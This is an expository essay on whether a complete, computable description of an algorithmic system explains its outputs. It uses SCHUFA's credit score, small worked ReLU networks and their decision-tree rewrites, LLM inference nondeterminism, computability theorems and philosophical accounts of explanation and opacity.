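# Formal and semantic explanation of algorithmic systems: can a closed, computable model explain how a system reaches its conclusions?

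## Two ways of explaining an algorithmic system

An explanation of an algorithmic system describes how the system gets from an input, such as a loan application, to an output, such as a credit score. A formal explanation sets out the calculation step by step, including the rules and numbers the system applies to the input. A semantic explanation describes the role each part of the system plays in producing the output. Both terms come from *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the British public sector. Both explanations are usually available when a programmer writes every line of a program, because the programmer had a purpose for each line. But when a computer works out the numbers from data, someone can have the whole calculation without knowing what any part of it is for.

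### A score that anyone can add up

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on about 68 million people, now publishes how it calculates its main score. According to SCHUFA, the score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points a person earns on twelve criteria. One criterion is how long the person has lived at their current address. According to SCHUFA's *Age of the current address*, a person earns no points for the first seven months and six points after that. The points then rise in yearly steps to 63 in the tenth year, and later to 75 at fifteen years and 94 at twenty.

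Suppose a lender uses only this score and refuses everyone below a cutoff. A woman who has lived in one flat for twenty years moves across town, applies for a loan a month later and misses the cutoff by 50 points. She can work out that the move lowered her score by 94 points and that she would have cleared the cutoff by 44 had she stayed. She therefore knows how the score was calculated and which entry led to the refusal, but not why an address should count at all. SCHUFA's one-sentence explanation is that, statistically, people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to get into payment difficulties. This describes recent movers as a group, but it leaves open why moving and payment trouble go together, and whether they do in her case.

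Her situation is simpler than a real applicant's. The simplified score came into use on 17 March 2026, and two German news organisations have since reported that SCHUFA also offers business customers other, more complex scores. dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* reported the bureau's reply that lenders rarely ask for its separate mortgage score and that banks decide on credit by their own internal rules. A real applicant may therefore face a model that nobody has shown her. The imaginary applicant is the better test because she doesn't have this problem, so secrecy can't be what is bothering her.

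### Models, parameters and training

The word "model" is ambiguous. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found two meanings. Some definitions treat a model as a representation of something outside it, as a weather model represents the weather. Others treat it as an artefact produced by training. Sun and colleagues use the second meaning for today's neural networks. They define a model as an architecture (the layout of the calculation) together with its trained parameters, and a system as that model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

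Parameters are the numbers in a calculation that stay the same from one input to the next. In SCHUFA's score they are the points in the table. Leslie's simplest example is a straight line,

$$y = a + bx + \varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the quantity to predict, and $a$ and $b$ are the parameters. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the error, meaning whatever part of $y$ the line misses. Training is the search for good values of $a$ and $b$. The computer takes past cases for which both $x$ and $y$ are on record and picks the pair that keeps the misses small overall, usually by minimising the sum of their squares. Then the parameters stop changing. A new $x$ goes in and $a + bx$ comes out. Nobody computes $\varepsilon$ for a new case, because nobody yet knows the true $y$.

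A neural network applies this idea with many more parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as layers of connected nodes, or "neurons", in which each connection has a strength, called its weight. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total, such as turning negative totals into zero. During training, an algorithm goes through a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Neurons in the middle layers come to respond to patterns in the data. In a network for images, the early layers might detect edges and the deeper ones faces.

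No one wrote those patterns in. Most of the difficulty in explaining trained networks arises because their inner parts come without names, unlike SCHUFA's criteria, whose names any applicant can read.

A network small enough to write out by hand shows the difference between the two kinds of explanation. Say a lender checks two files on each applicant, its own and a credit bureau's. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the lender's file shows a missed payment and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ be the same for the bureau's file. The network has two middle neurons and one output:

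$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
$$y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

For an applicant with a missed payment in both files, $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 1 and $y$ is 0. With a missed payment in only one file, $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is 1. With no missed payments, all three values are 0. This is a complete formal explanation, but a reader could check every line of it and still not know what the system is for.

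The semantic explanation goes like this. The value of $h_1$ is the number of files that show a missed payment. The value of $h_2$ is zero unless both files show one, and in that case its weight of −2 cancels the count. The output is therefore 1 exactly when the two files disagree. (If the lender then sends the application to a clerk to sort out the discrepancy, that is a fact about the lender, and no amount of staring at the three equations would reveal it.)

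### The glass box and its limits

Leslie calls the transparency of the bare calculation the "mathematical glass box". He writes that a model remains a "closed system of effectively computable operations" however complicated it is, and gives the example of a deep neural network with a hundred million parameters. "Closed" means that the rules, the parameters and the input alone determine the output. "Effectively computable" means that a person with enough paper and patience could work out the output by following a finite list of mechanical steps. Leslie says that every AI model is fully intelligible in this restricted sense. His claim is about models, and a product such as ChatGPT adds web access and other software to its core models, so it takes in much more than one model's parameters and a user's question.

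He then retracts most of this. He first says the formal account "cannot tell us much" about how or why the components turned certain inputs into certain outputs, then makes the stronger claim that it "cannot tell us anything" about the rationale behind a given outcome. In his view, it lacks the semantic explanation, which interprets the rules and procedures by their purpose in getting from input to output. He adds that the problem of interpretability arises with semantic explanation. A very basic model such as the straight line avoids this problem because it is linear, moves in one direction and has few parts.

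The mild sentence is hard to dispute, but the strong one makes a substantive claim, and the refused applicant looks like a counterexample to it. She used a published formula and some arithmetic to find that her address was the reason she didn't get the loan, so she surely learned something about the rationale.

A defender of Leslie could fairly reply that the explanation comes from the labels in SCHUFA's table. Without them, the person being scored would see only twelve numbered inputs and a rule for adding up their points. She could still calculate her score exactly, but learning that input seven, for example, contributed nothing would be of little use to her. On this view, the labels are a semantic explanation printed alongside the formal one.

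That reply works less well for the little network. Someone who has no idea what $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for can run all four possible inputs and find that the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This takes only more mechanical calculation, with no interpretation, and they learn something about why the network gave a particular output. Leslie grants that other methods can approximate and simplify models because the models are closed and computable. If so, the formal model must contain information about the rationale. So "cannot tell us anything" looks too strong as a claim about what a model contains, though it is much more plausible as a claim about what a person learns by reading through the steps, especially when there are a hundred million parameters.

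The terms "semantic" and "function" can both mislead. A semantic explanation of a translation program would describe what the program's parts do, not what the sentences mean. It might explain that one part matches pronouns to nouns. Leslie uses "function" both for the mathematical rule that pairs inputs with outputs and for what an individual part is there to do, as a pump is there to move water. "Mapping" is a clearer word for the rule, and "role" for what the part contributes.

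The difference matters because networks with the same mapping can have parts with different roles. Replace the three equations with

$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1)$$

and all four outputs stay the same. But now one neuron catches the case where only the lender's file shows a missed payment, the other catches the reverse, and nothing counts or cancels. Knowing the mapping completely would not tell anyone which of the two networks the lender was running.

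### Four facets of an explanation

Formal and semantic explanation cover two of the four aspects of human reasoning that Leslie thinks an explanation of an AI system should address. He starts from a definition of artificial intelligence as making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. Because such things take reasoning, he argues, an explanation should make the outcome intelligible as if a person had reached it by reasoning from evidence. Human reasoning involves logic, semantics (how and why things work as they do), social understanding (practices, beliefs and intentions) and moral justification. Logic and semantics matter most when engineers choose and design a model, and the social and moral aspects matter most when someone has to deliver its result to the person concerned. Each aspect also supports the next, since a technical account informs the account in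 everyday terms, which a moral argument can then use.

The list helps sort out what people want when they say they don't understand a score. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that reached German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, after the new score came into use. The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common such complaints are, but they do differ in kind. One person could not see which factors had lowered a rating, or how to improve it. That is a question about the roles of parts, and the published table answers it only partly, because a fall between the old score and the new one also depends on the old model. Another asked what their home had to do with their finances. That is a question about social meaning, about what links an address to a person's reliability in paying, and recomputing the score would not answer it. A 22-year-old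 objected that the score treated the ordinary circumstances of being young as risk factors. That is a demand for moral justification, which a person could still make after understanding everything else.

In one complaint that fits none of the four, a person disputed the address data itself and reported that SCHUFA would correct the entry only after seeing a registration certificate, which costs money. A closed system takes its inputs as given, so the score can be wrong even when the calculation is correct.

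Much depends on the "as if" in Leslie's starting point. He says that the factors behind a result are not its causes but reasons that support it, and that people can therefore criticise them as they would anyone's reasons. It is odd to deny that the factors in a sum of points are causes, since the zero for the address did lower the total. The statistics behind that zero are also evidence, good or bad, for treating recent movers as a risk, so both descriptions can hold. But people are the ones who put that evidence forward, and Leslie's guide leaves open whether the model contains a rationale for someone to find or people supply one so that they can hold the output to account. He wrote the guide as practical advice, and it led to further guidance on explaining AI decisions, which the Alan Turing Institute published with Britain's data protection regulator in May 2020 (The Alan Turing Institute,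 2021).

### The system and the decision

Leslie's strong claim concerns "a given outcome", but his definition of semantic explanation concerns the parts of a system in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers both when it defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, "including why it generated a particular output". The two kinds of explanation are better treated separately, because a person can have either without the other. The refused applicant has a decent explanation of her own case but very little idea why anyone built the score as they did. An engineer may know roughly what every layer of an image network contributes but be unable to say why the network labelled a particular photograph a dog.

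A formal account raises two questions. The first is whether it explains the system at all, or whether a complete list of steps is only a description from which somebody might make an explanation. This question is largely philosophical, because the answer depends on what explaining requires. The second is whether the account explains a particular decision, and much of the answer is mathematical. Given every parameter and one input, there are definite facts about which parts of the input were enough to determine the output and which changes would have reversed it. Whether anyone can compute those facts in a reasonable time depends on the model.

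## What the formal model contains and where it stops

Leslie's glass box depends on the model being closed and its operations being effectively computable. In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing gave computability an exact meaning by describing an imaginary machine that can work out whatever a person can by following rules with pencil and paper. The machine has a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one symbol, looks up the rule for that symbol and its current state, writes a symbol, moves one square and enters its next state. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) note in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* that such machines, unlike real ones, have unlimited time, memory and energy. An operation is effectively computable if one of these machines can finish it in a finite number of steps.

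Real computers are weaker than this idealised hardware. Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) point out in *Computability of Optimizers* that the idealised hardware can run any practical algorithm, so no ordinary computer can solve a problem that it can't. For example, no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever end. A simple network's calculation always ends because its designers choose the number of layers in advance, and it stops after the last one.

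A procedure can be computable without being closed. Suppose a clerk adds up an applicant's points, then rolls a die and adds that number too. The clerk can still work out the total with pencil and paper, but it no longer depends only on the application.

### One refusal in full

Suppose a lender runs a network with three inputs, each of them 0 or 1. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the applicant has a steady income, $x_2$ be 1 if they already have debt, and $x_3$ be 1 if they have defaulted on a loan before. The network has two middle neurons and a score:

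$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 + x_3 - 1)$$
$$s = 2h_1 - 3h_2 - 1$$

The lender approves the loan if $s$ is above 0, which completes the formal model. The model has eight weights and three constants, counting the two weights that are zero because $h_1$ does not use $x_3$ and $h_2$ does not use $x_1$.

An applicant has a steady income, some debt and an earlier default, so all three inputs are 1. Then

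$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 1 - 1) = 0$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; 1 + 1 - 1) = 1$$
$$s = 2\cdot 0 - 3\cdot 1 - 1 = -4$$

and the lender refuses. These values are the trace, the full record of every intermediate number for one input.

A reader could easily turn the trace into a causal story. The debt cancelled the benefit of the income in $h_1$. The debt and the default together activated $h_2$, which has the largest weight in the score and lowered it by three points. On this reading, the debt and the default caused the refusal. A lender could say so in a letter, and every number in it would be correct.

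The arithmetic is right, but "debt plus default" is so far only a hypothesis that fits it. A claim about what caused a refusal depends partly on what would have happened to a slightly different applicant, and the trace covers only this one. It doesn't show which of the three facts were enough to guarantee a refusal regardless of the others, or what purpose $h_2$ serves.

### Replay, check, edit, predict

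The formal model is still useful because anyone who has it can replay the decision and get −4 every time, without trusting the lender. They can also check the lender's statements, so if the letter gives the score as −3, they know the letter is wrong. They can edit the model and see the consequences before the change affects real applicants. For instance, if the last constant changes from −1 to 1, the score of someone with no steady income, no debt and no default rises from −1 to 1, and they get the loan. The refused applicant's score rises to −2, and they are still refused. The model can also be used to predict new cases. A person with a steady income, no debt and no default will have $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and $s = 1$, and will get a loan.

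This is more than anyone can do with a human loan officer, because nobody can show the same officer the same file twice under identical conditions, let alone change one of the officer's habits and leave the rest alone. But as with the earlier network for missed payments, none of this requires knowing what the inputs stand for, except when judging whether an edit was a good idea.

In principle, the same operations are possible for a large language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The obvious difference is size. According to msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, one model that researchers tested in 2025 has 235 billion parameters; the credit network has 11. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, a person doing one operation a second would need nearly 15,000 years to produce a single token.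 Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but even a tenth would take almost 1,500 years.

A data centre does this in a moment, so anyone with the parameters and the hardware can replay a model of this size. Reading the trace is impractical, because the account of the applicant's refusal came from inspecting two middle values and two weights, and nobody can inspect billions of them that way. Even plausible but wrong accounts are therefore hard to produce.

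### The same model as a decision tree

The same calculation might be readable in a different format. Leslie advises public bodies to look first at standard techniques that aren't opaque, such as decision trees. Most people can follow a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests where each answer leads either to another test or to a "leaf" that holds the result.

It turns out that a network like the lender's already is a decision tree, in the sense that anyone can rewrite it as one without changing a single output. The trick is in the $\max(0, \cdot)$ rule, which engineers call a ReLU. Each neuron either passes its total on unchanged or outputs zero, depending on whether the total is positive. Once someone knows which neurons are passing their totals on, the maximum signs drop out and the score is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs. So the tree tests the neurons one after another,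 and each leaf holds the sum that applies there. For the credit network this gives four leaves:

| Is $x_1 - x_2$ above 0? | Is $x_2 + x_3 - 1$ above 0? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $2x_1 - 5x_2 - 3x_3 + 2$ |
| Yes | No | $2x_1 - 2x_2 - 1$ |
| No | Yes | $2 - 3x_2 - 3x_3$ |
| No | No | $-1$ |

The first leaf can't be reached when the inputs are 0 or 1, because a yes to the first test requires $x_2 = 0$, and then $x_2 + x_3$ can't be more than 1. The other three leaves remain.

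The refused applicant's answers are no, then yes, which leads to the formula $2 - 3x_2 - 3x_3 = -4$. Income has dropped out, leaving only debt and default. The tree therefore makes the story about debt and default seem even more convincing than the trace did, but neither is a test of it.

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, gives the general construction. Let $W_i$ be the weights of layer $i$, and let $a_i$ list, for one input, the slope at which each neuron in that layer is working (1 if it passes its total on, 0 if it outputs zero). With the constants folded into the weights, the whole network becomes

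$$NN(x) = (W_{n-1} \odot a_{n-2})^T \cdots (W_1 \odot a_0)^T\, W_0^T x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by the slope of the neuron it comes from. For a given list of slopes this is a single matrix times the input, and the tree's tests do nothing except find out the slopes. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies* proves the equivalence for networks with one output and a threshold at 0, which is the lender's type; its full title is *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023). The trees in question are "oblique", meaning that one test can combine several inputs, as $x_1 - x_2$ does.

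Rewriting a ReLU network as a decision tree is simple in principle but quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. Each neuron adds a level to the tree and can double the number of leaves, so $d$ neurons give up to $2^d$ leaves. Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 neurons would already mean $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 quintillion. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, treat this growth as an advantage, because $M$ neurons can represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves. The network is a compressed form of the tree, so expanding it adds no information.

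For a very small network, the unpacking can still help. Aytekin trained one on 5,000 points of the curve $y = x^2$, with $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5. The tree had 16 leaves, but many of its paths were contradictory or redundant. For example, testing whether $x$ is below 0.32 is redundant once $x$ is known to be below −1.16. Removing these left five leaves, each with its own straight line. From this formal rewriting alone, he could see that the network had not captured the curve's symmetry, because its break points weren't symmetrical, and that its answers would get worse further outside the training range, because the lines at either end continued forever.

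They also came from a network with one input. Aytekin's other example sorts points in a plane into two interlocking half-moons, and with two inputs the tests already look like $-0.98x - 0.49y + 0.95 > 0$. The tree needs 39 parameters, while the network needed 15. His claim that the result holds for any activation (the rule a neuron applies to its total) needs some care. A smoothly curving rule has no finite list of slopes and, as he says, even one such neuron makes the tree infinitely wide. A finite tree requires replacing the curve with short straight pieces, and the tree is then equivalent to the approximation rather than the original network.

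Newer work has made the conversion much more practical. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, build only the branches that the training data use and add others if a new case needs them. On their test networks, the tree's outputs matched the network's to within machine precision. But they describe the resulting trees as "possibly too complex to understand" and reduce them to scores for how much each input matters. Image tasks may still be too big for the method. People find decision trees readable when the trees are short and each test concerns a single nameable thing, but an exact conversion doesn't guarantee either condition.

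### Whether deployed systems are closed

*Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) makes it a condition of algorithmic transparency that nothing outside the mathematical model affects the computation or its result. A model on paper meets this closure condition by definition, but the claim that a system in use meets it is empirical and quite often false, since ordinary systems break the condition in several ways.

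The simplest omission is the cut-off. The credit network produces a score, but a formal account of that score, however complete, leaves out the step where the lender compares it with 0 to reach a decision. If the lender moves the cut-off to −5, the refused applicant gets the loan, though every parameter and every number in the trace stays the same. German banks that buy SCHUFA's score and then apply their own rules are in the same position as this lender.

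A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and other software draws one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (jmason, 2025) quotes the standard account of this step, in which setting the "temperature" to 0 makes the software always take the most probable token. Even when the software does draw at random, computers usually generate "random" numbers by a formula from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who has kept the seed can repeat the draw.

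At temperature 0, the same prompt should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the reason in September 2025. The lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different completions, according to a summary on OpenAI's community forum. msuiche adds that the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens before diverging.

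The underlying cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$, the 0.1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting $10^{20}$ then leaves 0. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. If this sum were a credit score, a lender that approved only scores above 0 would refuse the applicant with the first order and approve them with the second.

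The order of addition can vary with how many other people are using the service. A server handles several users' requests together as a batch, and, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, the size of the batch affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, which changes the order in which it adds the numbers. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the lab's conclusion that this is the main reason nearly all such services give varying outputs, and that it happens on other kinds of chip as well as graphics chips. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because graphics chips do thousands of additions at once and don't always finish them in the same sequence. That can't be the full explanation, because when the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results agreed to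 the last bit.

So the answer one user gets can depend on how busy the service is with other users' requests. This makes the system open in an odd sense, because its output is still computable. Anyone with the parameters, the batch and the exact order of the additions could reproduce every digit. The usual formal description of a network, weights times inputs, omits that order because it makes no difference in ordinary mathematics. The credit network avoids this problem only because computers store small whole numbers exactly.

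The lab also published a fix, a version of the main operations that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 completions were identical, though they took longer to generate. LMSYS has since built a similar mode into SGLang, its software for running language models. An operator can therefore make the system closed in this respect by accepting slower speed, but nobody can tell from the model's parameters whether a given company has done so.

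Documents and tools make the system depend even more on things outside the model. A chatbot that searches the web before answering adds the pages it finds to the user's question, often along with hidden instructions from the company. All of this is input to the model, so the model remains closed. But the user typed only one sentence, and the answer also depends on a web page that may have changed by the next morning. If a lender's system calls another company's software to check an applicant's identity, part of the calculation uses parameters the lender doesn't have.

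In each of these cases, someone can restore closure by counting more things as input, such as the cut-off in force that day, the seed, the batch, or the text of each retrieved page. Someone must then keep records of those inputs. A seed takes almost no storage, but saving every retrieved page takes more, and the other company may not share its model at all. Leslie's claim about models still holds, but a refused applicant is dealing with a system, and she needs to know whether anyone kept enough to run her case again.

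### Exact numbers and digital machines

There is a more basic worry about the word "computable". Mathematicians usually define networks over the real numbers, which can have endless decimals, while digital computers work with finite strings of digits. A Turing machine can only handle a real number $x$ through a sequence of fractions $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ that close in on it at a known rate,

$$|r_k - x| \le 2^{-k}.$$

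Many sequences can represent the same number; for example, one can approach a half from below and another from above. Boche and colleagues call an implementation transparent if the outcome depends only on $x$ and not on which sequence represents it. They prove that a problem has a transparent implementation on a Turing machine exactly when the problem is computable, meaning that a machine can turn ever better approximations of the input into ever better approximations of the answer.

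Trained networks pass this test. Running one is a chain of additions, multiplications and activations, and if each link is computable, the chain is too. The negative result concerns a harder task, which is solving certain problems in general. Their main example is image reconstruction, as in a medical scanner that takes fewer measurements than there are pixels. One standard approach, basis pursuit, looks for

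$$\min_x \|x\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|Ax - y\|_2 \le \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ describes the scanner, $y$ is the list of measurements and $\varepsilon$ is the error the user will tolerate. In words, it looks for the image with the smallest total brightness that still fits the measurements. For any fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/4, no Turing machine can solve this for every $A$ and $y$ of a given size to whatever accuracy the user asks. The failure doesn't come from freak inputs, since it persists when the inputs are bounded and the individual problems are well behaved. An idealised analogue machine that stores real numbers exactly could solve the version with real-valued images, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one.

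"Transparency" here means only that the way a machine represents numbers does not affect the result. Boche and colleagues present this as a minimum requirement, and a network can meet it while remaining a black box in every ordinary sense. Their theorem limits what anyone can guarantee about a general-purpose solver, but it doesn't make a finished network any less computable.

The credit network has one weak point, the cut-off. Suppose the inputs are exact real numbers instead of zeros and ones, and a machine receives increasingly precise approximations of the score, which place it within 0.1 of zero, then 0.01, then 0.001. If the score is exactly 0, the machine should refuse credit, but it can never rule out a score slightly above 0, so it can never safely stop. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) prove the general result that no classifier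 over the exact real numbers is computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close to each other. They attribute the failure to the step that turns a number into a category. The network itself causes no difficulty because its output changes smoothly enough.

The same paper shows that, over the real numbers, no learning algorithm can recover every network exactly from a fixed number of its inputs and outputs, however helpful the examples are. For outsiders who see only a model's decisions, a log of those decisions is therefore not a general substitute for the parameters.

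Most of this goes away on an actual computer. If the inputs come from a finite list, any classifier is computable, because a machine could store the answers in a table. The credit network needs eight entries. A classifier for digital photographs would need vastly more, but still a finite number. The obstacle to recovering networks also weakens, because with whole-number parameters there is always some set of examples that would be enough.

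When the exact problem isn't computable, there is still no algorithm that can check for every input whether the rounded model's answer is close to the true one. In that case, a lender that records incomes to the nearest euro reaches a definite decision on every application, but it has no general procedure for certifying that each decision is the one the exact figures would have produced.

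## Whether complete formal knowledge is an explanation

Suppose a lender has kept all the records needed to rerun the computation that led it to refuse a loan. Whether someone with those records can also explain the refusal depends on what counts as an explanation. Philosophers of science have argued about that since the 1940s, usually with examples from physics or biology, and some now apply the same accounts of explanation to neural networks.

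### Deriving the output from the rules

One of the oldest of these accounts supports the lender. In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one general law that the deduction needs. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) illustrates it with a steel bearing that moves across a flat table. The law is that magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals, the particular fact is that someone has brought a magnet close, and the movement follows from the two.

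SCHUFA's address criterion works the same way. A person earns no points for the first seven months at an address. The woman who moved across town has been at hers for one month, so she gets no points. A neural network's output follows just as strictly from its parameters and input, although the deduction has many more steps.

Hempel and Oppenheim require an explanation to include a law, and it is open to doubt whether SCHUFA's scoring table counts as one. They wanted to exclude generalisations that are true only by accident. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast the law that all gases expand when heated at constant pressure with the coincidence that every member of one school board in 1964 was bald. Although SCHUFA wrote the table and can rewrite it, while the table is in force it behaves like a law for a single system, because it also covers cases that never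 came up. Anyone else who had moved a month ago would also have received no points for their address, whereas joining the school board would not have made anyone bald.

Erasmus and colleagues use the deductive-nomological account against the common view that neural networks have become too complex to explain. Suppose an output $x$ follows from a law $L$ and some facts $E$, and someone replaces $L$ with a longer list of laws that together imply it. With $\vdash$ meaning that the right-hand side follows from the left,

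$$L_1, \ldots, L_n \vdash L \quad \text{and} \quad L, E \vdash x \quad \text{give} \quad L_1, \ldots, L_n, E \vdash x.$$

The new deduction is harder to read but just as valid, so $x$ is as well explained as before. They argue that the same holds on three other accounts of explanation, where explaining an event means citing a statistical law that makes it more likely, tracing the causal processes behind it, or describing the parts and activities of the mechanism that produced it. Their indefeasibility thesis is that added complexity does not make a phenomenon any less explainable. It does make the phenomenon harder for people to understand. They use "interpreting" a network to mean turning one explanation of it into another that people understand better. Rewriting a network as a decision tree therefore helps only if the tree is easier to follow.

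The thesis is hard to fault on its own terms, because spelling out the premises of a valid deduction can't make it invalid. But it depends on which accounts of explanation one starts from. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, grants that it holds on all four accounts but objects that there is a fifth, the unificationist account, on which to explain is to bring many separate facts under a few patterns of argument. A derivation that needs new premises for every case no longer unifies anything, so complexity can defeat an explanation of this kind, which is how Erasmus and Brunet state the objection in their reply.

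Deduction can also run from an effect back to its cause, so a valid deduction doesn't always explain its conclusion. Given the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun, anyone can deduce the length of the shadow. They can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, someone who knows the woman's total score and her points on the other eleven criteria can use SCHUFA's rule to deduce her points for the address. That deduction is valid, but her score doesn't explain why she moved.

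### Models as mathematical objects

Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, tries to establish the direction of explanation without treating a model as a physical cause. Erasmus and colleagues, by contrast, describe a network that analyzes mammograms in causal terms. They treat the passage of the image through the layers as a causal process and the signals between nodes as causal interactions. Buijsman replies that those causes belong to the computer chip, whereas people want an explanation of the software, which is an abstract specification that many different machines could run. When a chip malfunctions, people say that it ran the model wrongly, which would make no sense if the model were just whatever happened in the chip.

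In his view, an explanation of a model shows how one thing depends on another, for example which output the model would have given for a different input. He adapts this view from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, but doesn't require the dependence to be causal. His view applies to training as well as to single outputs. Some facial recognition systems were much less accurate on darker skin, and the gap shrank considerably once developers made the training images more representative. The make-up of the data explains the gap because the gap depended on it.

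The direction of explanation is still a problem, because mathematical dependence can run both ways. A mother who shares 23 strawberries among three children gives each of them seven and has two left over. Anyone can work back to the 23 from the sevens and the two. Some philosophers reply that backward reasoning has no unique answer, since many inputs could have led to the same output. But existing software can find the smallest change to an input that would produce a given output, so the backward question has an answer too once someone has chosen a way to measure "smallest". Buijsman relies instead on the order of execution. A program computes its early values first and uses them to get the later ones, so overwriting the final score doesn't change the address entry. This also deals with the woman's move.

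Buijsman's appeal to the order of execution doesn't cover every mathematical explanation of a model. Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that, outside a few special cases, no scoring system can satisfy three common statistical measures of fairness between two groups at once. The theorem explains why a lender that equalises one measure keeps finding another unequal. It isn't about any particular program, so there is no order of execution to give the explanation its direction, and Buijsman accepts that the direction must come from somewhere else. The theorem is as formal as a trace and much more informative, so a formal account doesn't have to be a list of steps.

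On this view, the trace of one refusal isn't yet an explanation, because it covers one input and shows no pattern of dependence. Anyone can compute as many such patterns as they like from the model behind the trace. In practice, though, the model and the machine are harder to separate. Buijsman says that the two give the same answers as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. The language model that gave 80 different completions of one prompt had neither problem in the ordinary sense. To explain why two of those completions differed, one has to cite the batch and the order of the additions, which are facts about the machine's run.

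### What a person would need to know

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity in 2009, writing about scientific simulations. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* describes his definition as the earliest and most often cited. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if they don't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque to them if, given their nature, they could never know them all. Opacity is therefore a relation between a process and a person. The language model whose arithmetic would take a person nearly 15,000 years per token is essentially opaque to people at the level of single steps, though another computer can follow those steps easily.

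Whether a system is opaque to a person depends on which of its elements are relevant. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, suggests that an element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. That is sensible, but it makes opacity depend on explanation, so the definition can't settle whether a trace explains anything. Publishing a model's parameters makes it transparent if they are the relevant elements, but may help very little if the relevant elements are the patterns the network has learned to detect.

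Creel (2022), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of the code that implements it, and of how that code runs on particular hardware and data. People can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Engineers who had the algorithm and code of a language model still misjudged why its answers varied, because they were missing a fact about the run. With a trained network, people usually lack knowledge of the algorithm. The developers wrote the code and can log any run, but nobody wrote down the procedure that the network learned.

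Zednik sorts the possible questions more finely, with help from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which to study anything that processes information. Applied to a model that assesses the risk of a loan, they look like this:

| Question | Marr's level | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | The risk value it gives for each combination of inputs |
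| Why does it do that? | Computational | The regularity in the world that those values track, such as a link between income and repayment |
| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | The states and steps between the inputs and the risk value |
| Where does it do it? | Implementational | The hardware that carries out the steps |

Different people need different rows. A bank teller entering data needs to know what goes in and what comes out. A regulator looking for discrimination and an applicant who has been turned down both need to know why, which requires looking beyond the model at the world it learned from. Zednik illustrates this with a story he calls probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead. A complete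 trace of its computation for each photograph would have been correct, but nothing in it would have been labelled "cloud".

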